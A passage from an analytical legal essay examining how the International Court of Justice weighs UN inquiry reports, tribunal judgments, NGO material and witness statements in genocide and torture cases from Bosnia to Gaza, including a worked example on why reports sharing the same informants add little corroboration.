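| Refusal to acquit after the prosecution's evidence | Judges find that the evidence could support a conviction | None |
| Judgment after a full trial | Judges decide whether the prosecution has proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt | "Highly persuasive" on the facts, unless overturned on appeal |
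| Sentencing after a guilty plea | Judges check that the plea is voluntary and has a factual basis | "A certain weight" |

A full trial met the 2005 criterion that testimony be tested by cross-examination, and the Court listed other safeguards. The accused had a lawyer and could call witnesses. The prosecutor had to disclose material that might help the defence. The ICTY could require states to produce evidence, which no commission of inquiry can do. Trials usually lasted months or years, and both sides could appeal.

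The case of Momčilo Krajišnik, a Bosnian Serb politician, shows why the earlier steps counted for so little. In August 2005 the trial judges refused to acquit him of genocide halfway through the trial, because the prosecution's evidence could support a conviction. A year later, after hearing the defence, they acquitted him of that charge. An applicant could not safely have relied on the first ruling, because it did not decide whether he was guilty.

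The Court's objection to arrest warrant decisions may apply only partly to inquiry reports. Most commissions also use the reasonable grounds standard, but the Court objected partly because judges at the warrant stage make no definitive findings and generally do not hear the accused. A commission at least intends its findings to be final.

The Court did not strictly follow its own scheme. When describing killings at Luka, a detention camp in Brčko, it quoted the ICTY's refusal to acquit the former Serbian president Slobodan Milošević halfway through his trial. On expulsions and ruined churches, it quoted a review of the indictments against the Bosnian Serb leaders Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić. It had other evidence on each point, but it would have had little reason to quote these rulings if it gave them no weight. It was more careful with the same review's claim that many rapes were aimed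 at enforced pregnancy. It noted that this claim rested only on one outside adviser's testimony and one incident from a UN commission's report, and found no policy of forced pregnancy.

An indictment proves little, but the Court thought that a prosecutor's decision to leave out or drop a genocide charge might be significant. Croatia attacked this distinction in its own case against Serbia, arguing that prosecutors have discretion and may leave out a charge for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The International Court of Justice's *Application of Genocide Convention (Judgment)* (2015) kept the distinction but did not treat missing charges as decisive proof. It gave the omission more significance because the accused included very senior leaders, and because Milošević's indictment alleged genocide in Bosnia but not in Croatia.

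Croatia's objection is stronger against the 2007 judgment, in which the Court gave weight to cases where the prosecutor had withdrawn genocide charges in a plea agreement, as with the Bosnian Serb politician Biljana Plavšić. A prosecutor may well give up a provable charge to secure a conviction on another. The comparison between the two parts of Milošević's indictment is better evidence, because the same prosecutor charged the same man in both.

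The ICJ deferred to the ICTY on the facts and the guilt of the accused, but not on every point of law. In *Tadić*, the ICTY's appeal judges had reasoned that a state is responsible for an armed group's acts if it has "overall control" of the group. The ICJ rejected that test for state responsibility, noting that the ICTY tries individuals and had not needed to decide the point. It required proof that Serbia had given instructions for the particular operations or had effectively controlled them.

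### The Fall of Srebrenica

In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army captured Srebrenica, a town the UN had declared a "safe area" and where a Dutch battalion of peacekeepers was stationed. It then killed more than 7,000 Muslim men. The General Assembly later asked the Secretary-General for an account, which the United Nations published as the *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999), usually called by its subtitle, *The Fall of Srebrenica*.

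The Court gave this report "considerable authority" because of the care taken in preparing it, its comprehensive sources and the independence of the people who prepared it. The judgment quotes at length the report's description of its method. The report reconstructs the attack mainly from what the Dutch battalion and UN military observers reported at the time. It also uses the Dutch army's debriefing of its soldiers, completed in October 1995, and information from Bosnian Muslim, Bosnian Serb and international sources. People who had been in the town or had taken decisions higher up were interviewed, partly to check the Dutch debriefing and later books and articles. The Secretary-General also released information from classified UN files.

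For the executions, the report could draw on survivors' accounts, satellite photographs and the ICTY's forensic work. Investigators could not reach the execution sites until January 1996, and their findings supported much of what survivors had said.

The report disclosed its weaknesses. Lack of time and money had prevented many interviews. Most of the interviews conducted were not for attribution, although an annex listed the people interviewed, and the report omitted some sources to protect the ICTY's investigations. The Court still relied on it. An inquiry report can evidently carry considerable weight without naming the source of each statement, if readers can see what kinds of records it is based on and how they were checked.

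### What the Commission of Experts could prove

The UN had investigated the war much earlier. The Security Council set up a Commission of Experts under Resolution 780 (1992), which delivered its final report in May 1994. The commission's fieldwork began in December 1992 with a suspected mass grave near Vukovar, Croatia, according to the United Nations' *List of missions* (1994). An institute at DePaul University in Chicago collected much of the data for the report's annexes, which run to thousands of pages.

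The Court cited these volumes constantly, but on many of the worst incidents they contained witnesses' estimates that nobody had tested. The ICTY's later findings for the same places were often far lower:

| Place | Account in the Commission's report | ICTY finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kozarac, a Muslim town attacked in May 1992 | Witnesses' estimates of 2,000 to 5,000 dead | At least 80 Muslim civilians killed in the surrounding villages |
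| Omarska camp | Seven statements reporting 1,000 to 3,000 killings | At least 94 people killed |
| Sušica camp | A former guard who reported seeing 3,000 Muslims killed | The commander's guilty plea to nine murders |
| Luka camp | One prisoner's estimate of over 2,000 killed in a week | One man's guilty plea to 13 murders, eight of them at the camp |

The ICTY's numbers are minimums, covering only what prosecutors could prove against a particular defendant, so the gaps may overstate how much the witnesses exaggerated. Still, the two kinds of fact-finding could produce very different figures, and a judge who had to state a death toll would have had to choose between them.

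The Court found "overwhelming evidence" of massive killings across Bosnia and said it did not have to list them or give a total. That general finding required the Commission to show only that killings had happened on a large scale in many places. Serbia disputed numbers, motives and certain incidents, but never denied that Muslims had died in such killings, so the central fact was almost uncontested.

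The Court also cited the Commission's estimates that, during the siege of Sarajevo, nearly 10,000 people were killed or missing, 56,000 were wounded, and an average of 329 shells hit the city each day. The Commission reported that mosques around Prijedor were destroyed in separate dynamiting operations rather than in the fighting. ICTY judgments and Riedlmayer's survey supported that account.

The Commission's material was weaker evidence of individual atrocities. For example, Bosnia alleged that Serb soldiers had shot 36 Muslims in the hospital at Zvornik. Serbia replied that all of Bosnia's sources went back to one witness, and produced its own witness, who said the massacre had never happened. The Court noted that the ICTY prosecutor had never charged anyone with the alleged killings, and made no specific finding.

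### Why the later report carried more authority

The Court had said that it preferred evidence from the time of the events, yet it particularly praised a report written four years after the massacre. It offered no comparable assessment of the Commission of Experts, which had worked during the war.

Part of the explanation is that the Commission finished its main report more than a year before Srebrenica fell, so the report could not have been a source on the massacre. For events outside Srebrenica, the main alternatives to the report were the ICTY's trial judgments.

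The reports also differ in the records behind them. A report's publication date is a poor guide to whether its evidence is contemporaneous. *The Fall of Srebrenica* came out well after the attack, but soldiers and observers had written its main sources while the attack was happening. Those records could be checked against one another and against the physical evidence from the graves. The Commission had collected statements during the war and had much less opportunity to check them. According to the United Nations' *Introduction to the annexes*, staff had to stop entering data when the Commission's database went to the ICTY prosecutor.

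The same introduction describes the Commission's work as a basis for the prosecutor's investigations. Those investigations led to trials, and the ICJ trusted the trial findings more than the Commission's own.

### Intent and responsibility at Srebrenica

The UN reports and the tribunal's judgments served different purposes as evidence, most clearly on intent, where the ICJ relied on the tribunal. The ICTY's trial judges in the case of General Radislav Krstić had concluded that Bosnian Serb forces planned to kill all the Muslim men of military age in Srebrenica. They inferred this from the number and type of units involved, the coded language used to discuss the killings, and the scale and uniform method of the executions. The appeal judges upheld the finding of genocide. The ICJ saw no reason to depart from these conclusions and held that the intent existed from about 12 or 13 July 1995.

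The Court cited no UN report as proof of genocidal intent at Srebrenica, but *The Fall of Srebrenica* helped it date that intent. The report describes documents from Serb sources suggesting that the attack began with limited aims, which widened only when the town proved easy to take. An ICTY trial chamber reached much the same view, and the Court found that the genocidal intent was formed after this change of plan.

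For the rest of Bosnia, UN reports and trial judgments together proved massive killings, rape, torture and expulsions, but not genocide. The Court observed that the ICTY had found no genocidal intent in the people it had convicted of those crimes. In 1992 the General Assembly had called ethnic cleansing "a form of genocide", but the Court held that the phrase "ethnic cleansing" has no legal significance of its own. The Court also cited a UN report when it declined to find an intent to destroy Muslims and Croats. In that report, Tadeusz Mazowiecki, the UN's Special Rapporteur on the former Yugoslavia, had described the sieges as a tactic to make them flee.

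The Court could find that genocide had occurred without an earlier conviction. It rejected Serbia's argument that a conviction was required, because leaders who stayed in power and escaped trial would then also protect their state from responsibility. In 2007, however, the Court found genocide in only one place, where the ICTY had already found it.

The Secretary-General's report had more influence on the Court's findings about Serbia's own responsibility. The Court noted that the report did not establish any direct involvement by Milošević in the massacre, and this was one of several reasons for not attributing the genocide to Serbia. But the Convention also obliges states to prevent genocide. A state can breach that duty if it knew or should have known of a serious danger of genocide and did not use the means it had, even if it was not certain that genocide would occur. In considering this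 duty, the Court cited the report's account of a meeting on 14 July 1995 at which Carl Bildt, the European Union's negotiator, pressed Milošević for access to Srebrenica and its prisoners. The Court concluded that Belgrade could hardly have been unaware of the risk.

Serbia had therefore breached its duty to prevent the genocide. The International Court of Justice's press release, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007), announced this breach along with Serbia's failure to cooperate fully with the ICTY.

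The evidence about Belgrade's awareness was weaker than the praise for the report suggests. The report's description of the meeting came from Bildt's public account. The Court also cited the American general Wesley Clark, who testified that Milošević later told him he had warned Mladić "not to do this". Milošević denied saying it. This evidence was enough to show that Milošević knew of a danger, but it would have been weak proof that he knew of a plan to destroy a group.

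### Reports and unsigned statements in Croatia v. Serbia

Croatia accused Serbia of genocide during the war of 1991 to 1995, and Serbia made a counter-claim about Croatia's 1995 offensive against the Serbs of the Krajina region. The Court rejected both claims in 2015, applying the same standard of proof and test of source, process and quality. On Croatia's claim, the two states disagreed less about what had happened than about what it showed about Serbia's intent.

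The International Court of Justice gave evidential weight to a report by a UN Special Rapporteur because its author was independent and UN organs had requested it for their own work. The Court had no separate rule for NGO reports, which came under its general test for reports by official or independent bodies. It said it would apply that test case by case.

In practice, UN material already included NGO research. The Commission of Experts had used information from the NGO Helsinki Watch in its account of the prison at Foča. Its account of the deportations from Zvornik relied on 500 interviews by the Ludwig Boltzmann Institute of Human Rights in Vienna. A UN body does not make such research more accurate by repeating it, although it may have checked the research first.

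Croatia had also submitted a large number of individual statements. Serbia complained that some were unsigned, others did not explain how they were taken, and the Croatian police had taken some of them. Croatia answered that it had since collected many of the missing signatures and that some witnesses had given consistent evidence to the ICTY. When a judge asked, it conceded that its own courts would not admit the unsigned statements, and that an investigating judge would use such a statement to question the witness again and obtain a signed one.

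As usual at the ICJ, these defects affected only the statements' weight, but the Court could still give a statement no weight at all. It disregarded unsigned police records that appeared to be in the officers' own words and, when assessing events in particular places, statements that were not first-hand accounts.

The *Declaration of Judge Donoghue* states that Croatia's claim failed because genocidal intent was not the only reasonable inference from the conduct, not because of deficiencies in the statements.

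### When an independent observer is misled

The Court was stricter with the Croatian statements than with the interviews behind UN reports, which the judges generally could not read. The difference makes some sense, because a party's police force has an interest in the outcome. But the reasons the Court gave in 2015 for trusting the Special Rapporteur concern only who wrote the report and who had asked for it, not how the rapporteur found witnesses or checked what they said.

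Even the independence of *The Fall of Srebrenica* is open to question. The UN was examining a disaster in which its own peacekeepers had failed, and Kofi Annan, who submitted the report as Secretary-General, had run the UN's peacekeeping department at the time. Annan (2000), in *Srebrenica Tragedy Will Forever Haunt United Nations History*, acknowledged that the victims had been "led to believe that the United Nations would ensure their safety".

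The report is more credible where it describes the UN's own mistakes, since the UN was in effect admitting them. But the UN had some interest in spreading the blame when it described how much other governments knew. The Court used the report to assess what Belgrade knew and never discussed this conflict of interest. The report's detailed method is a better reason to trust it than the UN's independence.

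An independent investigator with a UN mandate can still give a misleading account of what he saw himself. Mazowiecki visited the detention camp at Batković in 1992 and reported that the prisoners did not complain of ill-treatment and seemed to be in good health. But witnesses told the Commission of Experts about frequent beatings there, and one man said that guards had beaten 13 prisoners to death in a month. Bosnia argued that the authorities had shown Mazowiecki a "model" camp.

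Serbia similarly relied on a visit to Manjača, a camp near Banja Luka, by an envoy of the Secretary-General, who found in 1992 that it was "being run correctly". A Muslim humanitarian organisation had seen poor hygiene but no signs of maltreatment. An ICTY sentencing judgment later recorded a former prisoner's evidence that up to 2,500 men had shared 90 loaves of bread and that most inmates had lost 20 to 30 kilograms. The Court found convincing evidence of terrible conditions in the camps but did not explain why it preferred that evidence to the visitors' accounts.

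## Checking timing, first-hand knowledge and corroboration

The visitors to Manjača were independent and had been inside the camp, yet they missed most of what was happening there. Judges therefore have to check individual statements in a report as well as who wrote it. For each statement, they need to know when someone recorded it, how that person knew, and whether anyone else found out separately.

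### When somebody recorded the evidence

Courts prefer evidence from around the time of an event partly because memories fade and witnesses fill the gaps with what they later hear from neighbours, journalists and earlier investigators. After survivors of an attack have lived together in a refugee camp for years, one may sincerely describe things that only her neighbour saw. An early account is also less likely to have been given with a lawsuit in mind. A soldier who radios his commander that his unit has entered a village is unlikely to be thinking about a future court case.

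Early evidence has its own faults. People in the middle of an attack see little of it, rumours spread quickly, and first casualty counts may include people who later turn up alive. The untested death estimates in the Commission of Experts' report are also early evidence, because they date from the war.

Later investigators can dig up graves, read files that were secret at the time, and interview people who were previously in prison or too frightened to talk. They can also compare accounts that nobody had compared before. A later report that relies mainly on records made during the event, as *The Fall of Srebrenica* does, combines early evidence with later checking.

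A later report may also correct an earlier one. Devaney notes that the Security Council created a second UN panel on the looting of Congolese resources to address errors in the first panel's work. The second panel could not do so, and a third had to follow. A judge with only the first report might never have learned of the errors.

Some reports appear too late for courts to use. Nicaragua sued the United States in 1984 for supporting the contras, rebels who were fighting the Nicaraguan government, and the war continued while the judges deliberated. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities* (1986), the ICJ considered only facts from before the end of the hearings. The judges knew of later developments from the international press, but neither state had commented on those articles. The Court could have reopened the hearings, but neither side asked it to, and the news suggested that the conflict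 had intensified rather than fundamentally changed. The same reasoning would apply to an inquiry report published after the hearings, since the accused state would have had no chance to answer it.

### What the witness knew directly

The Nicaragua case was difficult to prove because much of the alleged conduct was secret and the United States refused to take part in the merits phase, when the Court decides whether the claims are well founded. Sometimes it was clear that an attack had happened but not who had carried it out. The judges considered commissioning their own inquiry but thought it impractical, because the investigators might have had to work in several neighbouring countries and in the United States.

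Nicaragua called five witnesses. No American lawyer was there to cross-examine them, but the judges questioned them extensively. The ICJ separated what the witnesses knew directly from what they believed or had heard. It did not accept a witness's opinion that something had probably happened as evidence that it had, though an opinion might help the judges when combined with other material. It also gave little weight to hearsay, meaning what a witness had learned from somebody else. It quoted its ruling in *Corfu Channel* that such statements, without "personal and direct confirmation", were only allegations "falling short of conclusive evidence".

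If the Court applied this rule strictly to inquiry reports, few would survive. An investigator who interviews a refugee knows at first hand only that the refugee gave this account. The Court has not gone that far, and in the Congo and Bosnia cases it relied on UN reports that contained a great deal of second-hand information. There is some justification for this, because a good investigator asks follow-up questions and compares answers, which somebody who merely passes on a story does not do. But the distinction is still useful for reading individual passages, as these invented examples show:

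| Passage in a report | What the source knows directly |
|---|---|
| An investigator saw burned houses | The houses had burned, but not who lit the fire |
| A villager saw men in army uniform light the fire | Men in those uniforms lit it, but not necessarily that they were soldiers |
| A villager heard from her cousin that soldiers lit it | The cousin told her so |
| The commission believes that the army ordered the burning | Nothing directly; the commission drew this conclusion from other evidence |

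First-hand knowledge does not make a witness neutral. The Court observed in 1986 that courts generally find testimony more credible at first sight if it comes from a disinterested witness, who has nothing to gain or lose from the case, or if a party gives it against its own interest. In a case about atrocities, the survivors usually know most about what happened but have a stake in the outcome, while foreign observers who may be neutral often arrive after the killing has stopped.

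Two of Nicaragua's witnesses were members of its government, and the US secretary of state had sworn an affidavit. The two sides' accounts conflicted on certain facts. The Court was willing to use the parts of these officials' evidence that hurt their own government or that nobody disputed, and treated the rest "with great reserve".

For official statements, the judges also considered whether the words came from an official publication or from a newspaper or book, and whether they were in the speaker's own language or a translation. An inquiry report that quotes a general's speech from a translated news article is therefore weaker evidence of what he said than one that reproduces the official transcript.

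The International Court of Justice can sometimes hear from eyewitnesses itself. At the Myanmar hearings in January 2026, the judges heard three witnesses and an expert called by The Gambia, and one witness called by Myanmar, according to the *ICJ* page on the case by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a UN body that collects and preserves evidence to a standard suited to criminal trials. Impunity Watch's *Merits Hearings End in ICJ Genocide Case Between The Gambia and Myanmar* records that three eyewitnesses had lived in villages where the army carried out its operations. In its judgment, the Court dealt with oral testimony, written statements and UN investigators' reports under separate headings.

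Hearing a survivor in person lets both sides test her account. But if she had already given the same account to UN investigators, her testimony and the part of their report based on her interview would still come from one witness.

### Press reports and the single source

Many of the documents in the Nicaragua case were press articles and extracts from books. The Court treated them with great caution, even where they seemed objective. It held that they could not prove a fact by themselves but could in some circumstances help to corroborate one. They could also show that a fact was public knowledge, and the Court could give that public knowledge some weight.

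Six years earlier, the Court had been much more willing to rely on the press. The United States had sued Iran over the seizure of its embassy staff in Tehran, and the judges accepted the American account partly because press and broadcast reports were "wholly consistent and concordant" on the main facts. Part of the reason is probably that journalists could see much of the embassy crisis for themselves, since it took place in a capital city and was filmed by international media, while few could watch a covert operation on the Nicaraguan coast.

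The Court warned in 1986 that numerous reports of a fact may all come from a single source, in which case they have "no greater value as evidence than the original source". In its 2005 judgment, it applied this warning to the newspaper stories about Kitona. The same reasoning holds for UN and NGO reports, although the Court has been slower to apply it to them.

### How one set of interviews becomes several reports

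Suppose an NGO interviews eight refugees and publishes their accounts of a massacre. A news agency summarises the NGO's report, and a UN special rapporteur cites both. The General Assembly then adopts a resolution expressing alarm at the killings. A year later, a commission of inquiry asks the NGO to help it find witnesses and meets five of the same eight refugees. An applicant can now cite an NGO, the press, a special rapporteur, the General Assembly and a commission of inquiry, but all the information about the massacre comes from those eight refugees.

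Neither the commission's report nor the resolution adds another eyewitness to the massacre, although nobody in this example has behaved badly. The commission may have questioned the five refugees more carefully than the NGO did, and the resolution shows that governments took the matter seriously. Confidentiality makes it hard to detect that the two reports rely on the same witnesses, because the "farmer, 43" in the NGO's report may be "witness 17" in the commission's, and the judges usually cannot compare the names.

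Reports from within the UN can overlap in the same way. Devaney cites a commentator who said the Court treated evidence in UN reports on the Congo as "virtually conclusive". The "coincidence of reports" that persuaded the judges came largely from within one organisation, the UN.

The Court looked more closely at the basis for a UN body's statement in Ukraine's case against Russia over Crimea, decided in 2024. The UN committee on racial discrimination had expressed deep concern about reports of damage to the cultural heritage of the Crimean Tatars. The judges noted that the committee had taken no position on whether the reports were accurate and had not relied on first-hand evidence. Ukraine had not otherwise substantiated the allegation, and the claim failed.

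Repetition can also change what a source is taken to show. According to Courthouse News, Christopher Staker, who led Myanmar's legal team, told the judges in January 2026 that they could not assume an NGO report supported the fact a party cited it for, let alone proved it. The argument helped his client, but it is sound. If an NGO wrote that villagers "feared" 200 people were dead, and a later author cited it for 200 deaths, a judge who reads only the later report will think the number is better established than it is.

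### What independence is worth

This example uses invented numbers and is not a method courts use. Suppose a judge initially thinks an alleged massacre is as likely to have happened as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that investigators confirm 80 out of 100 true allegations but mistakenly confirm 20 out of 100 false ones. A report confirming the massacre is then four times as likely if it happened as if it did not. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, the judge should multiply the odds by four. After one report, the odds are 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 per cent.

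If two more teams confirm the massacre using separate informants, the judge multiplies the odds by four again for each team. The odds become 64 to 1, a probability of about 98.5 per cent. The odds rise this steeply because separate teams seldom make the same mistake. Out of 1,000 false allegations, the first team would wrongly confirm 200, the second would confirm 40 of those, and the third would confirm 8 of the 40. All three would confirm 512 out of 1,000 true allegations.

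If all three teams relied on the same informants, informants who misled the first team would mislead the others too. All three teams would then confirm about 200 of the false allegations and 800 of the true ones, so the odds would stay at about 4 to 1. The odds might rise a little if the later teams questioned the informants again in a way that could have caught a lie or a misunderstanding. The last row of the table assumes that each new round of questioning multiplies the odds by 1.5.

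| Evidence | Odds that the massacre happened | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three reports with separate informants | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| Three reports with the same informants | About 4 to 1 | About 80% |
| Three reports with the same informants, questioned again each time | 9 to 1 | 90% |

The starting odds also matter. A judge who initially put the odds of a massacre at 1 to 9 would reach a probability of about 88 per cent after three independent reports, but only about 31 per cent after three that shared their informants. A judge who counted the reports without tracing their sources could therefore conclude that the massacre probably happened when the evidence still left it unlikely.

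Separate informants can still share a mistake. If the government blames a shooting on rebels in stolen uniforms, 20 villagers who have never met may all truthfully describe the uniforms. Their accounts would barely change the odds on who did the shooting, because they would give the same description whether the government's explanation was true or false. The judge would need other evidence, such as a radio message or a witness who recognised an officer.

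### Questions to ask about reports that agree

A judge with several agreeing reports could put these questions to the parties or, where possible, to the investigators:

- Who originally saw or recorded the event, and how many such people or records remain once repeats are removed?
- How did each team find its witnesses, and did the teams use the same NGO, camp leader or interpreter?
- Had the witnesses heard or read earlier accounts before they gave their own?
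- Do the reports agree on the disputed point, or only on facts that the accused state accepts?
- Did the later investigators look for evidence against the earlier account, and did they reject any of it?
- Would the reports look much the same if the accused state's explanation were true?

Investigators can answer most of these questions without naming anyone. If they don't, the reports may contain clues. An unusual casualty figure, a misspelled village name or a wrong date that recurs in several reports suggests copying. So do footnotes that lead back to one interview, or later versions that are more certain than the first but contain no new detail. Small differences, like those over the date of Watsa's capture, are often a sign of independent accounts, because separate witnesses rarely remember everything alike. If nobody can show where the agreeing reports got their information, it is safest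 to count them as one source.

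## Using reports to obtain interim orders

Cases at the ICJ take years. The Gambia sued Myanmar in November 2019 and waited until November 2026 for judgment. Because people may die and evidence may disappear before then, the Court can order provisional measures, which protect the rights in dispute until it decides the merits. These orders bind the states they address. The Gambia got its order in ten weeks, and South Africa got its first order against Israel about four weeks after suing. At that stage, the parties have not exchanged their full written arguments and no witness has testified in court.

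The judges readily rely on UN reports at this stage. Their orders include little of the checking they do at the merits stage, such as examining a report's methods and whether other sources agree with it.

### What the applicant has to show

| Condition | What the applicant must show | What a report can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | The treaty it relies on appears to let the Court hear the case | Evidence that the two states already disagreed |
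| Plausible rights | The rights it wants to protect are at least plausible | Facts suggesting that those rights are at stake |
| Link | The measures it requests would protect those rights | Usually nothing |
| Urgent risk | There is a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm before the final judgment | Recent facts about what is happening and may continue |

The plausibility condition is unclear. The Court says it asks whether the claimed rights are plausible, not whether the other state has violated them. Taken literally, this test requires few facts, because a group like the Rohingya has a right to protection from genocide in any state that has joined the Genocide Convention. But when the judges apply the condition, they often cite evidence of what happened, as if they were also asking whether the accusation was plausible.

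Reports seem to have helped Ukraine obtain interim measures from the International Court of Justice in its 2017 case against Russia. Ukraine used reports by monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) to argue that Russian-backed groups were committing terrorism. The Court refused measures under the treaty against terrorist financing because Ukraine had not given it enough basis to find the required intention or knowledge. In the same order, it granted measures against racial discrimination in Crimea. For these it relied on a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) about Russia's treatment of the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars, and on an OSCE report about the decline of teaching in Ukrainian.

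### The Gambia v. Myanmar, January 2020

Myanmar tried to build on the 2017 refusal at the hearings in December 2019. Its lawyers argued that a plausible claim of genocide had to include evidence of genocidal intent, and that the claim failed if the evidence allowed any other explanation. This would have required the International Court of Justice to apply the merits test for intent within weeks of the case's start. The Court rejected the argument, reasoning that provisional measures exist to protect rights until the final decision, so the gravity of the charge did not oblige it to determine intent at that stage.

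The Court based its finding of plausibility partly on Myanmar's statement that it could not rule out that soldiers had used disproportionate force or had failed to distinguish clearly between fighters and civilians. The Court also cited a General Assembly resolution of December 2018 and the reports of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar (FFM), which the Human Rights Council had created in 2017. The FFM had concluded on reasonable grounds that "the factors allowing the inference of genocidal intent" were present.

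These sources overlapped more than the Court acknowledged. The resolution expressed "grave concern" at the FFM's findings, so it was not separate evidence. Myanmar's statement was independent of the FFM, but in it Myanmar conceded only possible violations of the law of armed conflict. The Court relied almost entirely on the FFM for evidence of intent.

The FFM's reports also supported the finding of urgent risk. They described mass killings, widespread rape and the destruction of villages since October 2016. The FFM estimated that about 600,000 Rohingya were still in Rakhine State in September 2019, and concluded that they remained "at serious risk of genocide". Myanmar pointed to its plans to bring refugees back from Bangladesh and to hold soldiers accountable. The Court answered that Myanmar had presented no concrete measures aimed at ensuring the Rohingya's right to exist as a protected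 group.

The reports also helped The Gambia with jurisdiction. In its summary of the order, the International Court of Justice (2020) noted that the FFM had welcomed The Gambia's efforts to bring a case, and that Myanmar had called the FFM's reports biased in a September 2019 speech. These facts helped show that the two states were in dispute before the case began, and the Court could use the reports this way without deciding whether they were accurate.

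The Court ordered Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts and preserve evidence. The Gambia had also asked it to order access for UN fact-finders, but the Court declined, saying only that this was not necessary in the circumstances.

Myanmar chose Claus Kress, a German law professor, as its judge ad hoc in the case, meaning a judge whom a party chooses when none of the Court's permanent members has its nationality. He still voted for every measure. In *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Kress*, Kress (2020) wrote that the Court had applied a low standard of plausibility to intent and had not come close to examining the question in detail. He thought the Court had asked roughly whether the case looked not bad, an easier test than whether it looked good. Even on that basis, he had hesitated over whether The Gambia's material was sufficient, and he stressed that the order "in no way whatsoever" prejudged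 the merits.

### Canada and the Netherlands v. Syria, November 2023

Canada and the Netherlands sued Syria in June 2023 under the Convention against Torture. Much of their evidence came from the Commission of Inquiry on Syria, which had been reporting since 2011. The hearing transcript cites the Commission 24 times and the Syrian Network for Human Rights, an NGO that documents abuses in Syria, 14 times, according to the network's *SNHR Welcomes the ICJ’s Order to Indicate Provisional Measures* (2023).

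Syria obtained a three-month delay of the hearing but did not attend, announcing its decision the day before the new date. Its written response arrived a few hours after the applicants had finished speaking, but the judges still took it into account. Syria argued that the applicants had presented no specific evidence of torture, and that their statement of facts covered only 2011 to 2014 and so could not show that the matter was urgent in 2023.

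In the International Court of Justice's *Application of the Convention against Torture* (2023), the judges found the applicants' rights plausible because the treaty protects individuals from torture and lets every member state demand compliance. They cited no facts about Syrian prisons for this finding. They left Syria's complaint about specific evidence until they assessed risk, and at that stage they quoted the Commission at length.

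In its most recent report, dated 14 August 2023, the Commission said it had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the government was still committing torture and ill-treatment. Reports from February and July of that year described similar abuses. These dates undermined Syria's point about 2011 to 2014. Other passages addressed responsibility. In 2021, for example, the Commission found that the violations were too consistent and too widely reported for commanders not to have known of them.

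The Court never said whether such general findings were the specific evidence that Syria had demanded. They probably did not need to be for assessing risk. A prisoner's danger depends on what guards in that prison system usually do, and a report on the pattern may be better evidence of this than proof of a single case from years ago. It is harder to defend the Court's failure to discuss how the Commission, which had worked without access to Syrian territory, found its witnesses and checked their accounts. Because Syria was absent, nobody at the hearing pressed the judges on this, but the Court could have explained in a few sentences why it trusted the reports.

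The judges voted thirteen to two to order Syria to prevent torture and preserve evidence. They did not order it to release arbitrarily detained prisoners or give independent monitors access, both of which the applicants had requested.

### South Africa v. Israel, 2024

In December 2023, during the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October, South Africa accused Israel of genocide. In its interim order the following January, the International Court of Justice (2024) cited UN agencies, officials and human rights experts, but no commission of inquiry. Humanitarian agencies publish situation updates to direct aid, usually without stating a standard of proof.

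The Court acknowledged that figures for Gaza "cannot be independently verified", but cited an update by the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA) that gave 25,700 Palestinians killed and about 1.7 million displaced. It also quoted a World Health Organization report, made after a mission to northern Gaza, that 93 per cent of the population faced crisis levels of hunger. In assessing plausibility, it also cited statements by Israeli leaders, including the defence minister's announcement of a "complete siege". Israel argued that the statements South Africa had cited were misleading at best and did not reflect government policy.

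In May 2024 South Africa asked for new measures because Israel had begun a ground offensive in Rafah, where more than a million people had taken refuge. This time Israel challenged the UN material directly. Its lawyers cited the 2005 Congo judgment and argued that the reports were not "sufficient evidence of a reliable quality". They said that UN bodies had written the reports without necessary information, including information that Israel held, and often without trying to obtain it. They also said that many of the reports relied on Hamas or on people whom Hamas could intimidate.

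The International Court of Justice (2024) did not answer the objection or include it in its summary of Israel's arguments. The order relies on an OCHA spokesperson's warning, press releases from the UN children's fund and the World Food Programme, and statements by the heads of the World Health Organization and UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees.

The objection that Hamas had influenced the sources could not have affected every fact. UN reports put the number of people displaced from Rafah at nearly 800,000, and Israel's own estimate was about the same. The two sides disagreed about whether those people had somewhere safe to go. Israel described a humanitarian area at Al-Mawasi with food, water and field hospitals, and said it had bought 40,000 tents, of which 7,000 had entered. UNRWA's head described sandy farmland with few buildings or roads and without the minimum conditions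 for aid. The Court preferred his account and observed that Israel had not provided sufficient information about the population's safety. This partly answered Israel, since a state that complains of missing information can supply it, but it did not address the claim about Hamas's influence.

The Court ordered Israel to halt its offensive in Rafah, though judges disagreed about the order's scope. According to the International Centre of Justice for Palestinians' *ICJ Orders Israel halt Rafah operations*, the order also required unimpeded access for investigators. South Africa had argued that evidence would disappear without it. The Court had refused a similar request against Myanmar four years earlier.

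Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court whom Israel had appointed as judge ad hoc, dissented. His *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Barak* objects that the Court relied mainly on UN officials' social media statements and on press releases, without asking what evidence was behind them. The Jerusalem Post's *Justice Barak criticizes ICJ order on IDF operation* quotes him adding that this was incompatible with earlier decisions to exclude second-hand passages from UN reports. The Court made such a decision in 2005 about the UN report on Congolese rebels. But it was then deciding on the merits whether Uganda controlled a rebel group, which calls for firmer proof than a warning that a hospital has closed. Barak's complaint that the Court didn't ask about the underlying evidence is stronger than his suggestion that it should have applied the same test as in earlier cases.

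### Is the leniency justified?

The main argument for leniency is that wrongly delaying an order does much more harm than wrongly granting one. If the reports are right, people may die while the Court waits for better evidence. The Court can revoke an order based on reports that turn out to be wrong, and the order does not declare anyone guilty. The orders against Myanmar and Syria also mostly repeated duties that those states already had, and a government that isn't committing torture loses little when a court orders it not to.

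This argument is weaker when an order requires a state to give something up. Israel said that a halt to the fighting would leave 132 hostages in Gaza and allow Hamas to continue its attacks. The danger to hundreds of thousands of displaced people gave the Court strong reasons to act, but an order that might have such consequences also called for a closer look at the disputed sources. The Court could have used a paragraph to describe Israel's objection and explain why the evidence was sufficient anyway, without delaying the order.

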